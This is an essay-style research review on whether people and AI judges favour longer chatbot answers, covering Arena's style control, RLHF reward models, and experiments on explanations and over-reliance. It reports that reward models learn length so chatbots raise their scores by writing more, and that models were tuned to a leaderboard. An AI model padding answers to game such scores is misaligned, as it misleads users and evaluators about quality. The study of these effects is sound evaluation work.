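Most experiments on explanations involve a few hundred people. Arena, a website previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, collects human judgments on a much larger scale. People compare two chatbot answers and vote for the better one, and the site reports more than 82 million votes (Arena, 2026).

The votes cover everything about an answer, including whether it is correct, and not every answer is an explanation. A user might ask for a poem, a computer program or the reason the sky is blue. The votes can show whether people tend to choose the longer of two texts, and how much length matters compared with formatting, but not how strong the effect would be for explanations alone. Voters also see both answers side by side, which makes a difference in length easier to notice than it was for the Reddit raters, who each read a single answer.

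### From votes to scores

According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site hides the names of the two chatbots until the user has voted, and votes between named chatbots don't count towards the rankings. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from paired comparisons. Each chatbot has a strength $\beta$, and the probability that chatbot $A$ beats chatbot $B$ is

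$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Two equally strong chatbots each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 in strength raises the stronger chatbot's chance to 62 percent. The fitted strengths are the ones that make the actual votes most probable.

A chatbot could get a high score partly by writing more. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, therefore introduced style control, which adds four differences between the answers to the formula:

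$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)$$

Here $z_1$ is the difference in length, and the other three are differences in the number of lists, headers and pieces of bold text. Each $\gamma$ is a coefficient that measures how strongly that difference goes with winning. For answers of $L_A$ and $L_B$ tokens, the length difference is

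$$z_1 = \text{normalised}\left(\frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}\right)$$

Dividing by the total length means that 20 extra tokens count for much more in a short answer than in a long one.

LMSYS estimated the length coefficient at 0.249. Suppose chatbot A writes 300 tokens and chatbot B writes 100. The relative difference is 200/400, or 0.5. LMSYS doesn't give the scale of the normalised difference, so suppose it is measured in standard deviations, each equal to 0.25. Then $z_1$ is 2, and length adds 0.249 × 2 = 0.498 to A's log-odds of winning. If the chatbots are equally strong and use the same formatting, A wins 62 percent of the time. The table gives other cases under the same assumptions.

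| Tokens in A's answer | Tokens in B's answer | Relative difference | $z_1$ | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 50.5% |
| 40 | 20 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 58% |
| 300 | 100 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.82 | 3.27 | 69% |

Suppose that A always writes 300 tokens to B's 100 and wins 62 percent of their contests. The ordinary model gives A a lead of about 0.5 in strength. Style control attributes the whole lead to length and scores the two as equal. It can do this because it estimates the length coefficient from all the chatbots' contests, in which the same chatbot often writes the longer answer to one question and the shorter answer to another.

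### Length, formatting and the rankings

LMSYS fitted the model with length and formatting together, and with each alone.

| Features in the model | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When the model includes all four measures, the coefficient for length is eight times the one for lists. Leaving out length makes the coefficient for lists more than three times as large, so much of the apparent appeal of lists is due to answers with lists tending to be longer. Leaving out formatting hardly changes the coefficient for length. The driving study lacked a joint model of this kind. For these votes, token count alone explains most of what all four measures explain together, though none of them captures syntax or reading difficulty.

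Style control changed the rankings of several chatbots considerably. Before it, three of those in the table shared sixth place.

| Chatbot | Rank without adjustment | Rank adjusted for length | Rank adjusted for length and formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 10 |

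Claude 3 Opus rose two places when LMSYS adjusted its rankings for length, and four more when it also adjusted for formatting. Formatting can therefore affect a chatbot's rank despite its small coefficients, because many chatbots have similar scores and a slight change can move one past several others.

These chatbots are long out of date, but the method is still in use. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboards, includes the extension for style. Arena has also tried adding emojis and tone to the model, and found that a positive tone helps a chatbot win. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two further corrections from May 2026, for votes collected during ordinary chats. One adjusts for voters' tendency to choose the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage of chatbots from the company whose model wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

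In August 2025, Arena made rankings without a style adjustment the default for chatbots that search the web, because style seemed to affect those votes differently. In June 2026, it added a leaderboard for AI agents based on signs of success or failure in real tasks, such as whether users download the files an agent makes.

### When longer answers are better

Style control makes the same deduction for length whatever the extra words contain. Suppose two chatbots write 300 tokens against rivals that write 100, and one uses the extra space for a second reason and an example while the other repeats itself. If voters reward only the first, the regression still estimates a single length coefficient, somewhere between the value of the useful words and the value of the repetition, and applies it to both. This removes some of the credit the informative chatbot earned, and it also lowers the repetitive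 chatbot's score even though voters never rewarded its extra length.

LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a question that needs reasoning. A chatbot that writes out the steps will produce a longer and probably better answer. If people vote for it because the steps help, style control may count part of that benefit as an effect of length.

Some evidence suggests that longer answers do well because they contain more information. In experiments for *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu et al. (2025) found that length affected AI judges' choices through the amount of information in the answer. For *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025), two researchers marked up 500 answers from ten language models and classed about 18 percent of the content as irrelevant. By that count, most of a typical answer isn't padding, though the irrelevant share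 could well be higher in the additional text of an unusually long answer.

An adjusted score is therefore better understood as an estimate of how a chatbot would do with answers as long as its rivals' than as a score with a bias removed. Only an experiment with padded answers could show how much of the length coefficient reflects padding. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of answer length.

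### Length as a training target

Human choices between answers also help to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model, a program that learns from these choices to score any answer. It commonly uses the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the scores of two answers in place of the strengths of two chatbots. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that get high scores. If people chose the longer answer somewhat more often, the reward model can learn to give longer answers higher scores, and writing more is one of the easiest ways for a chatbot to raise its score.

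In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of length in early open models. They trained small Llama models on three sets of preferences and compared the answers before and after training. To separate length from other improvements, they grouped answers whose lengths differed by no more than 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each group.

| Source of the questions | Who or what chose between answers | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
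|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (WebGPT) | People | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Technical questions (Stack Exchange) | Votes by website users | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| Conversations (RLCD) | Automatic labels | 59 | 94 | 27% |

On the general questions, nearly all the improvement in reward came from longer answers. The technical answers started close to the length limit, so they had less room to grow.

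The preferences in the data only slightly favoured longer answers, but the scores from the reward model for general questions had a .72 correlation with length. Singhal and colleagues then balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The correlation fell to −.13, but the model's accuracy in predicting people's choices also fell, from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The model seems to have learned little about what people wanted apart from length.

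The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer was to a target length. On the general questions, answers from this training beat the original model's 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent after normal training. The length-trained answers averaged only 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens but won just 48 percent of the time. Training for length must therefore have changed something besides length, perhaps by making the answers more descriptive. AI judges stood in for people in all these comparisons.

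Those AI judges may themselves have favoured length. In AlpacaEval, an AI judge compares a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for length by fitting a regression to the judge's choices and predicting what they would be if the two answers were equally long. The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from .94 to .98, which suggests that the judge had favoured length more than Arena's voters did. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges still chose the longer summary in about 74 percent of decided pairs, although the winner and loser differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. But in *Judging the Judges* (2026), Claude slightly preferred the original answers to versions expanded without new facts.

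Companies can also tune their models to a leaderboard. In April 2025, LMArena stated that Meta had entered a version of its Llama 4 model customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog, 2025). That version fell in the rankings when Arena adjusted for formatting, length, emojis and tone. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that private testing and access to Arena's data let companies fit their models to the leaderboard. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several unreleased versions and receive data from the conversations. If voters favour length, a company that releases whichever version wins the most votes will tend to pick one with longer answers, even if nobody at the company intended that.

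*The Leaderboard Illusion* opens with Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Length is an example. It may have been a sign of care in the driving study, but once developers train a chatbot on a score that rises with length, its answers get longer whether or not they contain more information, and length becomes a poorer sign of quality.

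### Whether people still favour longer answers

Users still tend to favor longer answers in recent votes. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users of a chat application sometimes compared two replies mid-conversation and could pick one or call a tie. A reply 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative won 67 percent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20 percent. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

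The gap between 20 and 67 percent overstates the effect of length, because the replies came from different chatbots and differed in other ways. Scale AI found that replies that took longer to load also got more votes, even after controlling for length. Scale AI suggests that people may take a longer wait as a sign of a more thorough answer, much as some participants in *Watching AI Think* did.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) makes a fairer comparison using PRISM, a public collection of conversations from late 2023. In each conversation, up to four chatbots answered the same prompt, and the user rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers and 1,396 people. It adjusts for which chatbot wrote the answer, where it appeared on the screen, and 11 other features of the text.

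| Feature of the answer | Change in rating per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 |

Of the 12 features, length was most strongly related to ratings. When people compared two answers from the same chatbot later in the conversations, the longer one still tended to do better, though the coefficient was only 1.84. People also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, even after adjustment for the other features. That perception had almost no relation to the researchers' measure of informational density, the number of numbers and names per 100 words.

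The answers in PRISM were short, with a median of 57 words, so a little more text could easily have added something useful to many of them, as in the experiments on route recommendations. The same coefficient might not apply to the much longer answers that current chatbots often give.

People who had asked for shorter answers in their feedback on other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. The researchers missed many requests about length in their search, but they found that 24 percent of people had asked for a longer or more detailed answer at least once, and 7 percent for a shorter one. So even if people prefer longer answers on average, a minority may prefer shorter ones.

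None of these studies changed the length of an answer on purpose. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told a chatbot, Claude Opus 4.6, to write legal documents, such as client emails and research notes, at three levels of quality. Practising lawyers then chose the better of two versions. The version meant to be better was longer in 99.3 percent of comparisons, so the lawyers' choices could have reflected either quality or length.

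The researchers then had the chatbot rewrite the weaker version to be longer than the better one, by about as much as it had been shorter. For example, if the better version had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new target was 1,400. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs, each based on a pair they had seen before. The better version won 43.7 percent of the time against the longer rewrites, compared with 70.3 percent before, a drop of 26.7 points (95 percent interval 11.3 to 41.1).

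To estimate how much of the original advantage went with length, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer helps the better version as much as being shorter hurts it. If $Q$ is the advantage from quality and $L$ the advantage from length, then

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

This attributes 13.3 percentage points of the original advantage to length and 7.0 to quality, so length's share is about two-thirds. The split is quite uncertain, since the interval for quality's share runs from 6 to 57 percent. The rewriting may have added useful analysis as well as words, in which case the lawyers had good reason to change their minds.

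Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that expertise protects people from the influence of length. In the original comparisons, the median judgment took less than two minutes, although the two versions often differed by hundreds of words, so the lawyers may have had to rely on a general impression. The size of the difference in length seemed to matter little. They chose the better version 64 percent of the time when the difference was smallest and 66 percent when it was largest. Yang and colleagues suggest that people may respond more to which document is longer than to how much longer it is.

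Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to change length while keeping the content the same. They took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena and had a language model write a plain and a wordier answer to each. Three people judged each pair, as did several reward models and AI judges. The models chose the wordier version 60.1 percent of the time, and their choices often differed from the human majority's.

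The researchers made similar pairs for lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Across these four features and length, the average correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −.12 for people and +.36 for a reward model. People thus seem less likely than the models trained on their choices to favour answers with more of these features, but an average over all five can't show how people felt about length.

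The wordier versions sometimes added information too. In one printed example, a 10-word answer on the benefits of exercise becomes a 41-word one that adds jogging, cycling, a daily minimum of 30 minutes and the stress hormone cortisol. It is also much harder to read, with phrases like "muscular fortification". People might have preferred it for the details or rejected it for the style. The 2015 experiment with superfluous psychological wording is a more direct test of whether padding raises ratings, even though it didn't involve chatbots.

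## Whether better-rated explanations help people more

Votes and ratings show which texts people like. To find out whether an explanation is useful, researchers have to test what it helps people do, such as notice that the AI is wrong.

### Catching mistakes at different lengths

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman and colleagues asked 24 professionals to judge whether 15 GPT-5 outputs, each 42 to 150 words long, were correct. Each output answered a question from a critical thinking test, such as whether a statement depends on a particular assumption, with a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight outputs were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion and left the reasoning intact.

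The researchers then divided the outputs by word count into short, medium and long thirds. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant judged an output correctly, with 95 percent intervals.

| Output | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 24.5% (12.7–42.2) | 54.2% (36.2–71.3) | 30.7% (16.9–49.1) |
| Right | 71.5% (53.3–84.7) | 81.1% (72.2–87.6) | 79.5% (54.2–92.7) |

People caught about half of the errors in medium-length outputs but under a third of those in short or long ones. With short outputs, they couldn't tell right from wrong, accepting about 72 percent of the right ones and 76 percent of the wrong ones. With medium outputs, they accepted 81 percent of the right ones and 46 percent of the wrong ones.

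The peak at medium length may not reflect an ideal length, because the researchers did not assign length at random. Each question came with one output of one length, so comparing lengths also means comparing questions. There were only seven wrong outputs, or two or three per length, so a single medium output with an obvious self-contradiction could produce much of the peak. The statistical model allowed for differences in question difficulty, but with so few questions it can't reliably separate difficulty from length. The intervals for short and medium outputs also overlap.

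The errors were also unusual because only the last line was wrong, whereas real mistakes often begin in the reasoning. A reader could catch the error by comparing the conclusion with the analysis, and some participants did notice a switch at the end. That comparison may be harder in a long text. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants who looked for errors in models' reasoning complained that it was too long and repetitive to follow easily, but such reasoning is often far longer than 150 words.

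The researchers didn't collect quality ratings, so it is unknown whether people also liked the medium outputs best. They cite an earlier study of note-taking in which people preferred more help from an AI but did better on a test after a moderate amount.

### Predicting what a model will do

Explanations might also help people anticipate an AI system's behaviour. Hong and Roth tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Their 28 participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one. They then read GPT-4's explanation of the first answer and predicted again. Their confidence rose by more than a point out of 5, but their accuracy rose by only two percentage points.

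That is 14 more correct predictions out of about 700 at each stage, which could be due to chance. People always saw the explanation second, so some of the added confidence may have come from thinking about the question twice.

Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. One participant read that a national programme offers free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and used this to predict the model's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. In other cases, a plausible detail misled people. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an explanation that persuades people without showing them how the model will answer.

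The experiment compared having an explanation with having none, so it doesn't show what a longer explanation would do. The closest comparison used AI judges instead of people. Step-by-step reasoning raised the weaker judge's accuracy by an average of .30, and a justification the model wrote after answering raised it by .32. For the stronger judge, the gains were .15 and .16. The more thorough reasoning therefore brought no additional benefit, but this may not apply to people, who gained far less from explanations and agreed with the AI judge only about 60 percent of the time.

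### Relying on right and wrong answers

A more common test is whether explanations help people decide when to accept an AI's answer. Accepting a right answer is called justified reliance, and accepting a wrong one is called over-reliance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta, half of which were wrong. Some answers were a single sentence, and others came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. Participants gave their own answer to each question and rated on a seven-point scale how well Theta had justified its answer.

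| What came with Theta's answer | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong | Justification rating, right answers | Justification rating, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

Explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, both when they were right and when they were wrong. People thought the explanations were equally good in both cases. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who saw only an explanation rated its justification 1.6 points higher than people who saw only sources, but were only about half as likely to answer correctly themselves.

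Whether explanations improve accuracy overall depends on how often the AI is right. Without sources, they raised accuracy by 11.0 percentage points when Theta was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when Theta was wrong. If these effects stayed the same for an AI that is right a share $p$ of the time, the overall change would be

$$11.0p - 4.6(1-p)$$

Explanations add nothing to people's average accuracy when the AI is right about 30 percent of the time. They add 3.2 points at Theta's 50 percent and would add 9.4 at 90 percent. An explanation can therefore increase over-reliance and still make people more accurate on average, although this may not be worthwhile if the resulting mistakes are serious.

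People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, so the share is about half. The evidence is limited because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers hadn't planned them. But it suggests that additional detail is useful when readers can check it against the answer.

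In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern when people judged whether claims were true. Participants who read ChatGPT's explanations were right 87 percent of the time when its verdict was right and 35 percent when it was wrong. People without help scored 61 and 49 percent on the same two sets of claims. The explanations included the verdict, so the experiment can't separate the influence of ChatGPT's reasons from that of its verdict.

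Another group read ten Wikipedia passages per claim, averaging 188 words each. They took 2.5 minutes per claim instead of one, and were about as accurate overall as those with explanations (73 and 74 percent), but they scored 54 percent on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong. They probably did better on those claims because the passages didn't argue for a verdict, not because the passages were longer. Each group had only 16 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

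The experiment with Theta, like the prediction study, tested whether having an explanation made a difference. Removing an explanation removes its reasons as well as its words, so neither study isolates the effect of length. Steyvers and colleagues did vary length, and found that longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

### The gap between ratings and performance

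Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* that the explanations people like best don't always lead to the best decisions, so ratings aren't a reliable shortcut for finding out which explanations help most. Their participants looked at photos of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer, and 65 people saw two kinds of explanation for its recommendations. One listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed four similar meals.

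People trusted the AI more with the ingredient lists than with the similar meals (3.68 against 3.44 out of 5), and 63 percent preferred the lists. But when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 48 percent of the time with the lists and 63 percent with the similar meals. When it was right, they did about equally well with both. The researchers repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

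In the same experiment, people who saw explanations rated the AI as more helpful than those who saw only its recommendations (3.78 against 3.26) and were also more accurate (74 against 68 percent), which is some evidence in favour of ratings. A designer following the ratings would have rightly included explanations, but would have chosen the kind that made errors harder to catch.

Preferences also changed with the task. In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision instead of making their own, and 62 percent preferred the similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI forces people to study the explanations, so they prefer the kind that takes less thought. When people make their own decisions, they can ignore an explanation or just accept the recommendation.

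Later studies have had mixed results. In the Social Security experiment, Shymanski and colleagues also tested what 189 people had learned about choosing filing ages. After practising with informative explanations, people missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years after empty explanations and 2.87 after none. Satisfaction with the agent didn't differ between the two kinds of explanation, and it barely correlated with a person's error (−.07). But people who felt the explanations had helped them understand made smaller errors (−.32), as did those who felt the practice had prepared them well (−.39).

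These correlations suggest that asking people what they learned is more informative than asking whether they enjoyed working with the agent. But hindsight may explain part of the relation. People saw their error after each test question and gave their ratings at the end, so those who had done well could have credited the explanations.

Ratings may also be a better guide to how much explanations help people when the explanations are correct. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify line charts. Highlighting was meant to show which part of each chart the AI had used, but for three of the four groups it was partly in the wrong place. Across all groups, ratings of qualities such as satisfaction, detail and completeness had correlations of .65 to .83 with one another but at most .24 with prediction accuracy.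 The correlations with prediction accuracy were .28 to .43 in the group with fully correct highlighting and mostly close to zero in the other groups.

In the group with the least accurate highlighting, people correctly predicted the AI's decision only 52.5 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing. Yet 37 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This is a problem for using ratings to evaluate explanations, because someone who has only the ratings can't tell whether people understood the AI or just thought they did.

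Ratings can also understate how much an explanation helps. According to *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), counterfactual explanations improved people's performance but were rated lower for satisfaction and simplicity, while rule-based explanations got the highest ratings. In the experiments with aliens, longer rule lists got worse ratings even where accuracy hardly changed.

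One possible reason is that people judge their understanding relative to the information in front of them, as *Better Together?* (2024) proposes. A detailed explanation could teach someone more and still lower their rating, because they see how much they don't understand. If so, length can raise ratings by making an explanation look thorough and lower them by making the subject look difficult.

### Whether satisfaction matters in itself

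Satisfaction is still worth measuring, because people may ignore explanations they dislike. Buçinca and colleagues expect that preference and trust may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI's explanations, and they recommend using ratings alongside measures of performance. For some purposes, such as choosing a restaurant, a satisfying explanation may be much of what a person wants.

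People do skip explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted which university students would drop out. They made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In 44.8 percent of cases, they spent under five seconds on the explanation. The researchers also hid an instruction inside one explanation, and 87 percent of the people shown that explanation did not follow the instruction.

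People in the study may have skipped the explanations because they saw no need to read further, rather than because they disliked them. The hidden instruction was in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and people generally took only about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them.

Getting people to read an explanation doesn't guarantee that it helps them, either. People took about four times as long to make their final choice with a text explanation as with a suggestion alone, though text takes time to read. When the AI disagreed with people who had no experience of AI and gave them a text explanation, they switched to its answer 77 percent of the time if it was right and 73 percent of the time if it was wrong.

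Satisfaction may stop people from checking an answer. In the experiment with Theta, participants could write a follow-up question or say they were satisfied with the response. When the answer was wrong and had no sources, 65 percent wrote a question if there was no explanation, but only 28 percent did if there was one.

### A test of length and usefulness

A decisive test would vary length and information separately, then measure both ratings and decisions. Each explanation could come in four versions.

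| Version | Words | Relevant reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 50 | 1 |
| Padded | 150 | 1 |
| Condensed | 50 | 3 |
| Detailed | 150 | 3 |

The difference between the short and padded versions measures the effect of length, and the difference between the padded and detailed versions measures the effect of information at the same length. The condensed version would show whether people need the extra words to make use of three reasons. Friedman and colleagues propose a follow-up with explanations of 50, 100 and 150 words that all contain the same information. Adding a 100-word version to this design would test whether people really catch the most errors at a medium length.

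Every question should appear in all versions, with a right AI answer for some people and a wrong one for others. If the researchers assign the versions at random, easy and hard questions will be equally common at each length, which they weren't in the error-detection study. Another group should see the AI's answer without an explanation, to show whether any version helps. The wrong answers should include false facts and faulty reasoning as well as wrong conclusions, because a longer explanation might expose one kind of error and hide another.

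*Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) has useful measurements for studying explanations of recommendations. The researchers recorded how long each explanation was on screen, removed it, and asked participants whether they would accept the recommendation. Participants answered eight comprehension questions, then rated how well they had understood and how much effort it had taken. A test of length should also collect separate ratings for satisfaction and sufficient detail, since padding could raise one without the other. People should give all their ratings before they find out whether their decisions were right, so that the outcome doesn't influence them.

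The task also has to leave room for improvement. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) value an explanation by how much it improves decisions on a specific task. They first calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do with all the available information, and how well they would do knowing only how common each outcome is. If the two results are close, even a perfect explanation can't help much. In their medical example, full information improved the result by roughly 25 percent. They cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found no significant improvement from explanations. Some of those studies may have used tasks with little room for improvement. The method also scores each decision by its consequences, so researchers can give serious mistakes more weight.

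To analyse the decisions, researchers could model the probability $P_{rq}$ that person $r$ answers question $q$ correctly:

$$\log\frac{P_{rq}}{1-P_{rq}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 L + \beta_2 I + \beta_3 LI + W(\beta_4 + \beta_5 L + \beta_6 I + \beta_7 LI) + u_r + v_q$$

Here $L$ is 1 for the longer versions, $I$ is 1 for versions with three reasons, and $W$ is 1 when the AI is wrong. The terms $u_r$ and $v_q$ allow for differences between people and between questions. The effect of padding is $\beta_1$ when the AI is right and $\beta_1 + \beta_5$ when it is wrong. A similar model for the ratings would show whether padding raises them. If padding raises ratings but $\beta_1 + \beta_5$ is negative, people prefer explanations that make them worse at catching errors.

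Padding might also raise ratings without changing accuracy. As with the route recommendations, showing that accuracy is unchanged requires researchers to choose the largest difference they will ignore. Baer and colleagues chose 10 percentage points, or two more errors in 20 predictions. With about 50 people per group, they could rule out a loss of accuracy that large when the share of highlighting in the right place fell from 70 to 55 percent, but not when it fell from 100 to 85 percent.

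The number of wrong answers matters most because over-reliance means accepting answers that are wrong. If people catch 40 percent of errors with one version and 50 percent with another, researchers would need roughly 390 judgments of wrong answers per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The error-detection study had 168 such judgments, about 56 for each length.
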